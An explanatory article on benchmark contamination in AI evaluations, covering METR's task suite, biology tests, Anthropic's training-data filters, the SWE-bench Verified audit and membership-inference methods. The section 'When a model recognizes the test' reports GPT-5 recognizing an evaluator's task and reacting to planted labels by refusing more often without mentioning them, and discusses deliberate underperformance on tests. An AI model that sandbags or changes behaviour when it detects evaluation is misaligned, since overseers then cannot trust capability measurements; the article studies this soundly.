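Readers need to know what a test measures to judge which kind of recall matters, and reports don't always make that clear. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them, but includes no example. Reed and colleagues could not determine whether the questions required the model to retrieve facts or to reason and plan. The difference matters because having read the relevant papers is part of the capability being tested if the model had to retrieve facts, but could let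 it skip the planning if it had to plan.

Tests built from published material are the most exposed to contamination. ProtocolQA, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks about laboratory protocols, many of which are public, and anyone can download most of its questions. For its o3 report, OpenAI changed the format from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make the test harder and more realistic. This change would remove the advantage of a model that had memorised only the letter of the right option, but a model that remembered the text of that option or the original protocol would still have an advantage.

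The Virology Capabilities Test is better protected against contamination. SecureBio does not publish the questions, and they concern practical troubleshooting, much of which laboratory workers learn from experience and seldom write down. Both features make it less likely that a model was trained on the answers. Still, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all reported results on versions of the test in spring 2025, so they or their contractors must have run their models on its questions.

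The difference between public and private tests matters most when evaluators compare models with people. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Five of the six tests came from published benchmarks, so a reader could easily mistake any prior exposure to the questions for expertise. The comparison on the sixth, the virology test, was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version.

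Some evidence indicates that models have not memorized whole biology tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite an observation that scores on several published benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the official answers are wrong. A model that had memorized the answer key would reproduce those errors and score close to 100%. So models probably don't recite whole keys, though they may still recall some answers.

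### The dispute over METR's tasks

In autonomy testing, the argument has centred on METR's time horizon. The March 2025 version used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 came from SWAA, a set of single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds; 97 came from HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours; and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take eight hours or more.

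METR labels each HCAST task by how private it is, as far as METR knows. A "fully private" task is one that only METR has seen and used. A task that is online is labeled a "public problem", or a "public solution" if its solution is online too. The label "easy to memorize" marks public solutions that a model seems especially likely to retain.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reports that 64 HCAST tasks, about 34% of the total, have public solutions, and argues that models have almost certainly trained on them. METR's time horizon uses only part of HCAST, so he tried to find out how many of the 64 it includes. He worked with families of similar tasks and could confirm 35 of the 46 families in the published suite. Eleven had public solutions and another ten had public problems, so he concluded that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination.

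Those counts are imprecise. With 11 families unconfirmed, the share of families at risk could be from 46% to 70%, and families differ in how many tasks they contain. Witkin also assumes that availability implies an effect, even for problems whose solutions are not public.

Even so, a modest amount of recall could raise a measured time horizon considerably. A model that, by skill alone, completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 37.5% of two-hour tasks has a true horizon of one hour. If it has also memorized the solutions to a fifth of the two-hour tasks, it completes those plus 37.5% of the rest, which adds up to 50%, so its horizon appears to be two hours. This example is simplified, because METR fits a curve to all the tasks rather than reading off one point.

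If recall doubled every model's horizon, METR's trend line, which is plotted on a logarithmic scale, would move up without changing slope. Contamination distorts the trend only if it affects some models more than others. One reason to expect this, according to the *Notes* contributor, is that later models can train on test material that did not exist when earlier ones were built. If the true horizon doubled every seven months and recall added one extra doubling over 28 months, evaluators would count five doublings instead of four and estimate a doubling time of 5.6 months.

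To see whether this had happened, the contributor repeated METR's analysis on fully private tasks and extrapolated to the date when models would complete month-long tasks half the time. The first attempt left out the SWAA tasks, because the contributor was unsure how private they were, and moved that date back by almost a decade. After members of the METR team replied that they had written the SWAA problems themselves and never published them, the contributor added those tasks and corrected the post.

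| Tasks used | Extrapolated date, all models | Extrapolated date, models since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full METR suite | before 2030 | before 2028 |
| Fully private HCAST tasks | mid-2039 | mid-2032 |
| Fully private HCAST tasks and SWAA | mid-2030 | mid-2029 |

The corrected result looks reassuring for METR but rests on very little data. A METR researcher pointed out that only 32 of the 170 tasks remained in the first re-analysis, which widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. All 32 were too hard for models before GPT-4, so the usable data covered about two years instead of six, and the error in the slope grew by another factor of three. Together, these effects make the error bars 6.9 times as wide. When the researcher used only these tasks and the trend from 2024 to 2025, the 80% interval for when models would be able to do month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to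 mid-2047.

The researcher found a doubling time of roughly eight months with SWAA and RE-Bench included, close to the seven months in the main analysis but with large error bars. SWAA is a poor substitute for private long tasks. It anchors the early part of the trend, when models could do only very short tasks, and results on a 30-second task are weak evidence of whether recall helps on a five-hour one. RE-Bench is not fully private either. METR has published the problems, compresses the solution files to keep web crawlers from reading them, and asks developers not to train on them.

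The re-analysis is therefore too weak to show whether contamination distorted METR's trend. The two-year delay for models since GPT-4o deserves some attention, because those are the models that could have trained on HCAST tasks. The contributor's own task, for instance, dates from April 2024. But the delay is small compared with an interval of more than two decades.

METR's researchers did not claim much precision in the discussion. One said the team was most confident that the trend was exponential, followed by the exact doubling time, the individual horizons, and finally whether the results apply to real software work. Another wished for 170 high-quality private tasks but said there had not been time to make them. The team had already spent over $150,000 measuring how long people take to complete tasks. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it was published.

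Witkin considers contamination a minor problem next to METR's small and unrepresentative sample of human testers, but he counts it among the reasons to abandon the graph. His reaction shows a weakness in the argument from caution, whose defenders assume that readers will treat an inflated result as a warning. Some readers will instead dismiss the measurement as discredited, and may then ignore a real increase in capability.

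### When a model recognizes the test

The argument also assumes that exposure never lowers a score. This may be wrong if the training data contains descriptions of a test, even without answers. A model that has read about an evaluator's tasks could recognize one and behave differently, for example by refusing to attempt it or by deliberately doing badly. The score would then be too low, and a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability could miss it.

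METR reported that GPT-5 identified one of its tasks during testing. The model may have read about METR's tasks in training, but it could also have recognized the task from its wording or from files in the test environment, or guessed correctly from a general knowledge of what METR does. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as September 2024, about six months before METR published its time horizon paper. If that date is right and covers all the training data, the paper can't be the source, though earlier descriptions of METR's work could be. However, cutoff dates usually describe pretraining, and post-training data can be more recent.

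Ivanov also quotes an experiment in which testers planted false labels in some tasks, indicating the type of evaluation or the behaviour they wanted. GPT-5 refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities or that refusal was the desired behaviour, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Because the testers had invented the labels and put them in the tasks, the model could react to them without having memorised any particular test. General training may still have taught it what such labels mean and how to respond to them.

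To distinguish these explanations for the METR task, someone would have to search GPT-5's training data for descriptions of the task, or show that the model knew details that appeared nowhere in the test environment. Outsiders have limited material for the second approach. Sato, who answered questions about METR's evaluation online, said METR had removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning from the public version, but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

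Recognizing a test does not necessarily change a model's score. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose. That is reassuring for this evaluation, but the judgment depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intentions. In the experiment with planted labels, someone who saw only the final answers would usually have missed the influence.

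### What biological and chemical test reports must disclose

STREAM contains 28 criteria for developers' reports of chemical and biological benchmark results. None is specifically about contamination, but an appendix covers it under the criterion on alternative testing conditions. To comply fully, a report should state whether the developer checked the training data for benchmark content and, if so, briefly summarize the results.

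STREAM requires little on contamination. A report can earn partial credit for the criterion without mentioning contamination, and a developer that didn't check for it can meet the contamination item by saying so. STREAM doesn't specify how to search, or require the overlap percentage, the number of copies or separate scores for exposed and unexposed questions. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting template for developers omits contamination, so a developer who only filled in the template could overlook the issue.

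Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria they list, at least one report satisfied the criterion in part or in full. No report satisfied the other seven. They graded each criterion as a whole, so a grade on alternative testing conditions does not show whether the developer had looked for contamination.

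Some transparency requirements could increase contamination. Under STREAM, a report should include at least one example question and answer for each test. Reed and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of exposure, but consider it much smaller than that of publishing the whole test, and they allow developers to black out sensitive details. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, likewise lists test sets that risk contamination among the things an evaluator may withhold.

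## What can a developer find by searching its own training data?

STREAM covers whether a developer checked its training data for test material, but search methods vary widely. Searching for exact copies takes little compute but misses anything reworded. A looser search finds more copies, though some harmless text gets deleted as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, describes three automatic filters followed by searches by hand, in enough detail for readers to work out what the filters would miss. Anthropic also reports a case in which test material got past the filters.

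### Exact copies

Anthropic first searched its training data for exact copies of test questions paired with their answers, and removed every document with at least five such pairs. It considers this effective for multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

A document with four question-and-answer pairs stays in the corpus. All 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, could therefore pass this filter if they were spread across fifty web pages with no more than four on each. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose a limit of five. The limit probably spares articles that quote a question or two as examples, and pages that match a short question by coincidence. But training on an article that quotes a question and its answer exposes the model to that pair as much as training on a long list that includes it.

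An exact search can also fail because a copy has an extra line break or writes a formula in another notation.

### Approximate copies

For tests with longer questions, Anthropic added an approximate search, which it calls fuzzy decontamination. It listed every run of 20 consecutive tokens (a 20-gram) in the tests and training documents, and dropped documents whose runs overlapped with any test by more than 40%.

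Suppose a question is 120 tokens long. It contains 101 runs: the first covers tokens 1 to 20, the second covers tokens 2 to 21, and the last covers tokens 101 to 120. If the percentage refers to the question's runs, at least 41 of them must match. An unbroken copy of 60 tokens contains 41 runs, so a page that quotes one continuous half of the question word for word has just enough matches to trigger the filter.

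A few scattered changes can hide a copy better than leaving out a large part of it. Replacing one token in the middle of the question stops all 20 runs that include that token from matching. The table shows how many runs still match when the changed tokens are at least 20 apart and not too near the ends, except in the last row, where they are 15 apart.

| Changed tokens in the copy | Runs that still match | Share of the 101 runs | Removed? |
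|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 81 | 80% | Yes |
| 2 | 61 | 60% | Yes |
| 3 | 41 | 41% | Yes |
| 4 | 21 | 21% | No |
| 8 (every fifteenth token) | 0 | 0% | No |

Changing every fifteenth token leaves at most 14 consecutive tokens unchanged, so no 20-token run still matches the original. Many paraphrases change more than that, and a translation changes nearly every token.

Anthropic doesn't state what the 40% is a percentage of, which affects what the filter removes. If it means 40% of the document's runs, a 2,000-token web page that includes the whole question word for word has 101 matching runs out of 1,981, or 5%, and stays in the training data. If it means 40% of the whole test, a page that copies one question from a test of thirty equally long ones overlaps by about 3% and also stays in. The filter would then remove only pages that reproduce more than twelve of the thirty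 questions.

A 20-token rule probably also misses some matches that help a model, because in the ConTAM study, runs of about eight tokens best identified the items on which models had gained. But ConTAM only counted matches, whereas Anthropic deleted the documents it flagged, and an eight-token rule would have made it delete a lot of harmless text. A developer could avoid this trade-off by using a rule that requires long matches to delete documents, then one that accepts shorter matches to measure what remains.

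### Canary strings

Anthropic's third filter depends on help from the people who write tests. Researchers introduced the canary string in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. They put the same long hexadecimal string into the task files and asked developers to exclude any document that contained it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that many later benchmarks extended the BIG-bench string to make their own, so that a developer who filtered only for the original would exclude those tests too.

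Anthropic filters for the BIG-bench string and for another from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. It drops either the document that contains the string or the whole collection the document belongs to. Dropping the collection helps when, for example, a software project has the string in one file and the test questions in another.

Unlike both text filters, a canary filter works without a copy of the questions, so it can exclude tests the developer has never heard of. But someone who copies a question into a forum post will seldom copy the canary string too, and some people who uploaded open copies of HLE and GPQA deleted it.

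Anyone can check whether a model has learned the canary string by asking for it. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned it, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 more recently reproduced it. The string is too long to guess, so a model that reproduces it must have seen it in training, unless it looked the string up on the web during the conversation. It probably saw the string more than once, since models tend to forget text they have seen only a few times.

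This does not prove that the model learned any test questions, because it could have picked up the string from blog posts about AI evaluation that also contain it. Checking whether the model knows the test items requires asking it for them. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) describes such a check on GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training. The model perfectly recalled large portions of four of the 19 tasks tested, including a simple arithmetic task and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4-base had therefore learned some of the test material as well as the string.

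A model's failure to produce the string is equally weak evidence that its training data was clean. The model may have trained on copies of the test that lacked the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely for the model to memorize it.

Anthropic filtered training data for the BIG-bench string, but Claude Opus 4.5 can still reproduce it. The LessWrong post concludes that Anthropic's public statements don't give enough information to reconstruct how this happened. The string may, for instance, have been split across two lines, which an exact search would miss, or have entered through data that the filter did not cover. Either way, the filtering failed to keep out some text containing the string, but this doesn't indicate how much test material came with it.

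According to the post, Dave Orr confirmed that Google does not filter for canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark text. The post argues that Google will miss tests it didn't think to exclude, blog posts in which a model works through test problems, and discussions of a test question among, for example, bird experts. A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's filter looks for the questions themselves, so it should catch the blog posts and discussions whether or not they contain a canary string. The commenter considered this a stronger method than filtering for canary strings.

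The commenter is probably right about tests that Google knows about. The bird experts would be unlikely to add a canary string to their discussion, so a canary filter would miss it. But unlike a question filter, a canary filter can exclude a test that Google has never seen. The two methods fail in different cases, and searching for one fixed string takes little compute, so there is a good argument for using both, as the commenter would have done. Gemini 3 Pro's ability to reproduce the string is expected under Google's policy and isn't evidence that the question filter failed.

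### The mathematics problem that revealed a leak

After running the three filters, Anthropic searched the remaining data by hand. It looked for descriptions of its benchmarks and for their questions and answers, trying fragments and rearrangements of each. It found low levels of contamination for many tests, including HLE, but gave no figures.

The searches were less successful for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students. In one problem, contestants consider a randomly chosen subset of the positive divisors of 2025. They must find the probability that the subset is non-empty and the least common multiple of its members is 2025, write it in lowest terms as m/n, and give m + n as the answer.

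Since 2025 is 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 only if the subset includes a multiple of 3⁴ and a multiple of 5². Twelve of the divisors are not multiples of 3⁴, so 2¹² = 4,096 subsets fail the first condition. Ten are not multiples of 5², so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets fail the second. Eight are multiples of neither, so the two groups of failures have 2⁸ = 256 subsets in common, and the solver has to add these back to avoid subtracting them twice. The number of suitable subsets is

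32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128. The answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude Opus 4.5 also reached 27,904 but then mistakenly subtracted one for the empty set, which the count already excludes because it contains no multiples. This left 27,903/32,768, and the model correctly checked that the fraction can't be reduced. It wrote out the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but gave the result as 237.

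A mistake in the working normally leads to a wrong answer. Here the answer was right even though it contradicted the sum written beside it, so the model probably got it from somewhere other than its written calculation. The simplest explanation is that the model recalled the answer. The transcript alone does not quite prove this, because the model had reached the correct count earlier in its working and might have reduced the correct fraction without writing down the steps. Anthropic therefore describes the result only as "suggesting memorization".

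Anthropic also found evidence in the training corpus, where reworded AIME questions, official solutions and AI-generated answers had survived its attempts to remove them. It explains that differences in formatting can hide such documents from the filters. Together, the two findings are fairly strong evidence that the model had access to AIME answers in training and at least once gave a correct answer that its own working did not support. But Anthropic does not state whether the documents it found included this particular problem, how many AIME problems they covered, or how many copies of each there were.

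A count of the test questions found in the training data would have helped readers interpret a later result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warns that contamination may have inflated it. The card refers to the Opus 4.5 card for its decontamination methods. If half the questions had been in the training data and the model got all of those right, it must also have got 99.58% of the others right, and contamination would hardly matter. If all the questions had been in the data, the score would not show how well the model does on problems it has not seen.

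### Images and the searches of 2026

By April 2026, Anthropic had extended its filters to images. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes dropping any training sample with an image whose perceptual hash matches that of a test image. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from how a picture looks, so a resized copy usually gets the same or a very similar code, but a chart redrawn in another style probably would not.

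Anthropic then looked for remaining traces of CharXiv Reasoning, a test with questions about charts from scientific papers. It chose questions with distinctive answers, because an answer such as "3" would match many unrelated documents, and searched the entire pretraining data for exact matches. Despite the image filter, it found "the majority" of the question-answer pairs, though it is unclear whether this means most of all the pairs or only most of those with distinctive answers. The filter can remove a pair only when the picture accompanies it, so pairs copied as plain text could get through.

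The search for MMMU-Pro, another test with images, found a large fraction of the test's pictures. They came mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of web documents. MMMU-Pro draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites, so a model can train on its source material without training on a copy of the test. This is derivative contamination, and withholding the test would not have prevented it.

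After training, a developer can't simply delete what it finds, because the model has already learned from it and retraining a large model is very expensive. It can only decide what to do about the score. Anthropic published the AIME score with a warning. For CharXiv, it altered 100 questions so that the answers changed, found that the model did better on these than on the originals, and published the score. It left out the MMMU-Pro results because it judged that few of the questions could be altered in this way without changing their difficulty.

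Leaving out the score was reasonable. But two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.9% on MMMU-Pro without tools, and that score has the same problem if the same images were in Opus 4.6's training data. The Mythos Preview account of MMMU-Pro does not address this possibility.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no separate section on contamination. For coding tests, it refers readers to the Mythos Preview card, for which Anthropic scored that model's answers for signs of memorization.

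In these accounts, Anthropic describes the overlap as "low levels", "the majority" or "a large fraction". It does not give the percentages an evaluator would need to work out how much the overlap could inflate a score.

### Data that a search can miss

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, conversations with users who had agreed to this use, and data it generated itself. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it lists web data, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. The text filters work best on verbatim copies of published tests, but several of these sources can contain test material in other forms.

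**Synthetic data** can pass on what an older model has memorized. If a developer asks a model that has memorized AIME problems to write thousands of practice math problems, some may be the same problems with new names and numbers. These would have no canary string and would share few long runs of text with the originals. Searching the older model's training data would reveal the risk, but the developer may not have that data if another company built the model. After finding AI-generated AIME answers in its corpus, Anthropic suggested that people who run public tests also attach canary strings to the models' responses.

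User conversations can contain test questions that evaluators or other users typed in. A conversation may include only one question, followed by the model's own answer instead of the official one. Such a conversation would fall far short of five exact pairs. The 20-gram rule would catch a complete question if the 40% is measured against the question, but not if it is measured against a long conversation.

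Licensed books and journals may include the source material for a test. If the test's writer rephrased that material, a search for the finished question will find nothing. The developer would have to search for the source material instead, which requires the writer's notes on where each item came from. Contractors can cause a similar problem if they base their exam-style questions on published tests.

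Reinforcement-learning tasks are even harder to search. A task can consist of instructions, files and a program that checks the result, with no written answer. The model produces its own solutions over many attempts, and training reinforces the successful ones. A search of the instructions would find a copied test task but could miss the same problem with different file names and a new description. Anthropic's account of its decontamination refers to the "training corpus" and the "training data mix" but does not mention reinforcement-learning tasks, so it is unclear whether the searches covered them. This matters because reinforcement learning comes late in training, so the effect of exposure has little time to fade.

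Developers also sometimes train on test material deliberately. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples. Anthropic first said that it had trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it said that it had used a reshuffled set drawn from both the public training and public test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private set, which the model had not trained on.

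The replacement scores avoid direct contamination, though practice on hundreds of public puzzles may still help a model with new ones in the same format. Claude Opus 4.6 also trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but had no training specifically for the successor test, ARC-AGI-2. It scored 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69% on ARC-AGI-2. Since ARC-AGI-2 is harder, the gap does not show how much the practice contributed. The correction shows that a developer with full access to its training data can still misdescribe it, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing the error.

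None of the text searches can find a private test that the developer does not have. This especially affects dangerous capability tests, because evaluators often keep the questions private to prevent contamination. If one of their files leaked onto the web, the developer could recognize it only by a canary string, which whoever copied the file might have removed.

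## What can an evaluator find out without seeing the data?

A developer can search its training data but may not have the evaluator's test. An external evaluator can't search the data, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test, which researchers call membership inference. The methods available depend on what the evaluator can get from the model. Every public interface returns text, and some also return the probability the model gave to each token. Someone who can run an open model on their own computers can calculate the probability of any text, including a whole test set.

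### Asking the model for the test

The simplest method is to give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which the prompt includes the benchmark's name, the portion of the benchmark the item comes from and the item's opening words. An exact or nearly exact completion is a sign of overlap with the training data. In another version, the evaluator withholds a detail that nobody could work out, such as one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, because subject knowledge can be enough to derive the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one.

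A model's failure to complete a test item is much weaker evidence about its training data than success. Training on a test can make a model better at predicting the test's text without making it able to recite that text, as happened with the small models trained on a single copy of MATH. Developers can also fine-tune a model to avoid revealing its training data, and it may then refuse to complete items it has memorized.

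### The SWE-bench Verified audit

A case from February 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn from text alone. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original human-written fix is public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company came to suspect that models were remembering these fixes.

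GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and guessed that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. The correct version was 4.1.

Some faulty tests favor models that remember the solution. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Even a good programmer would fail such a task without knowing the name, which a model would know if it remembered the original fix.

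OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the fix and the tests, and could use 15 turns to try to elicit the same information, changing its approach as it went. A second model rated how much each response revealed. OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for signs that GPT-5 had given the answer away, and its staff read the examples it published.

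All three models reproduced specific material, but the published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's identification number. It returned a close version of the description and the exact fix, including the line numbers. This is very strong evidence, because the number gives no clue to the content.
- Claude received a task number and a short description of the change. It named the file and function and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the project's earlier code. Claude had clearly learned that code, but it might have done so without seeing the fix.
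- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a hint that the software should not query a database when the username is missing. It produced the exact two-line fix. A programmer could have guessed most of it from the hint, though the fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

The models may have learned all of this from the projects' public pages without being trained on the benchmark itself. That would be derivative contamination, but a model that has memorized the fix can still pass without solving the problem.

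OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, so a reader can't use the audit to estimate the overlap or correct a score. It also says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures. Using the same procedure, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, where no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro and has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

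### Using token probabilities

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can look for signs that a model was trained on a text even if the model can't reproduce it. Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to the text in its corpus, so a text in the corpus should get a higher probability than a similar text outside it. The basic method averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a text (the negative of this average is the loss). But most words are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on the text, and including them in the average makes the difference harder to detect.

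Min-K%, a method from 2023, therefore uses only the least likely tokens. With K set to 20, the score for a 100-token question is the average log-probability of its 20 least likely tokens. If even those are fairly probable, the method classifies the question as part of the training data. A successor, Min-K%++, also adjusts each token's probability before averaging.

Researchers often measure such methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 11 open models that had known training data and ranged from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. On individual documents, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.58. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of unseen documents, it correctly flagged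 only 11.8% of seen ones.

Suppose a model has seen 100 of a test's 1,000 questions. At those rates, Min-K% would correctly flag about 12 of them and miss the other 88 or so. It would also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 unseen questions, so nearly four in five of its flags would be false.

When Lau and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on the texts, the method did much better, detecting 48% of them at the same false-alarm rate. It may therefore be more useful for finding recent, concentrated exposure than for finding a few copies scattered through a web corpus.

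Even these modest results can be too favourable, because seen and unseen texts may differ in other ways. Researchers often take the unseen texts from after the model's training cutoff, so those texts mention newer events and products. Lau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in their documents, without using any language model, and it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.72.

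Another method, zlib, compares a text's probability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original datasets but fell to 0.55 on models fine-tuned on randomly chosen datasets, where seen and unseen texts no longer differed systematically. Much of its earlier success had probably come from differences between the seen and unseen texts.

To prove that a model trained on a text, an evaluator has to know how often a model that had never seen the text would behave the same way. For a commercial model, that would require training another copy without the text, which no outsider can do. Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das and others argued in a 2025 position paper that membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. Lau and colleagues accept the same limit for evidence from a model's outputs. This objection is strongest when the evidence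 is a small difference in probability, and weaker when a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, because the chance of doing that by accident is negligible.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no second model. It compares the probability a model assigns to a test in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. The order of questions in many tests is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a model that was not trained on the test to find the published order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which.

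The evaluator calculates the probability of the whole test in its published order and then in m random orders. If b of the shuffled versions score at least as high as the published one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (m + 1)

If the published order scores higher than each of 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. For a model that has not seen the test, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first 1% of the time. With 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, however much higher the published order scores. A p-value of one in a billion would require about a billion shuffles.

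To get smaller p-values with little computation, Oren and colleagues divide the test into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions. Within each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across the groups is larger than expected by chance.

The method was tested on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for the experiment on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets, most of about 1,000 questions. It missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, it began to detect some sets at two copies and became reliable at about four.

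In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model of similar size gained about 15 points on multiple-choice questions it had seen four times. A test set could therefore appear in the training data often enough to raise the score and still be near the limit of what the ordering test can detect.

Oren and colleagues also tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks. Apart from MMLU, the only notable result was for Mistral on ARC, a set of school science questions. They consider its p-value of 0.001 borderline. They ran about 30 such tests, and 30 tests of clean models would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

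The method can give false positives when the order of the questions isn't arbitrary, as it did on MMLU. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical literature. Neither model could have seen the questions, so something in the files must have made the published order more probable. Oren and colleagues left out those files and found mild signs of contamination for Llama 2 and Mistral, but no longer regarded the result as proof. They ask test designers to shuffle their questions before publication and to state that they have done so.

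The method can find only copies that keep the test questions in their original order. It would miss questions scattered across web pages, and it is poorly suited to fine-tuning data, which developers usually shuffle. The evaluator also needs to see the probability the model assigns to long passages the evaluator supplies, and few commercial interfaces provide this.

### What reinforcement learning does to the evidence

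Most of these methods predate reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied search agents) tested ten detection methods on such models in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025). They fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on half the questions from six science and mathematics benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then applied reinforcement learning on other questions.

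For the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the test questions raised the average score by 8.8 points over fine-tuning on clean data alone. The model's loss then separated seen from unseen questions with an AUC of 0.75. After a short period of reinforcement learning, the AUC fell to 0.61, and with more training it approached chance. The AUC of the best method, which compares the model with a reference model, fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

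The higher scores largely remained, fading more slowly than the evidence of contamination. Wang and colleagues report that scores stayed inflated by 7.1 points, but this compares a contaminated model that had reinforcement learning with a clean one that had none. When both had it, the difference was still 5.0 points.

Wang and colleagues rule out simple forgetting, because further fine-tuning on clean data left the contamination detectable. Reinforcement learning makes correct answers more probable by rewarding them. The model was already confident on questions it had seen, so its confidence rose more on unseen ones, and the difference narrowed. The researchers trace this narrowing mainly to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC of the loss fell by 2 points instead of 14.

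Contamination was even harder to detect in a second experiment. Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason and, as the last step of training, fine-tuned them on test questions with worked reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet almost every detection method performed close to chance. These methods rely on a difference in confidence between questions a model has seen and questions it hasn't, but the contaminated models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions.

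In those experiments, the model learned the test questions from worked answers. If a model is trained on the questions only during reinforcement learning, its probabilities may show no trace of them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, point out that pretraining and fine-tuning make particular texts more probable, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever solution the model finds. This leaves no training text with an unusually high probability for the evaluator to detect. In their experiments, existing detection methods performed close to chance.

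Their alternative, Self-Critique, looks for a model that is stuck on one route to an answer. The evaluator asks for a solution, shows it to the model and asks for a different one. For each token of both solutions, the evaluator calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p·log p

where the sum runs over all the tokens the model could have written next and p is the probability of each. Entropy is high where the model is undecided and low where it is nearly certain. If the two solutions have similar patterns of entropy, the model may have settled on a path for which training rewarded it. The score is the cosine similarity of the two patterns multiplied by the length of the shorter solution divided by that of the longer.

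Tao and colleagues report improvements in AUC of up to 30% over earlier methods, on mathematics and logic problems and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They describe the evaluator as seeing only outputs, but calculating entropy requires the probabilities of the tokens the model did not choose, which many commercial interfaces don't supply.

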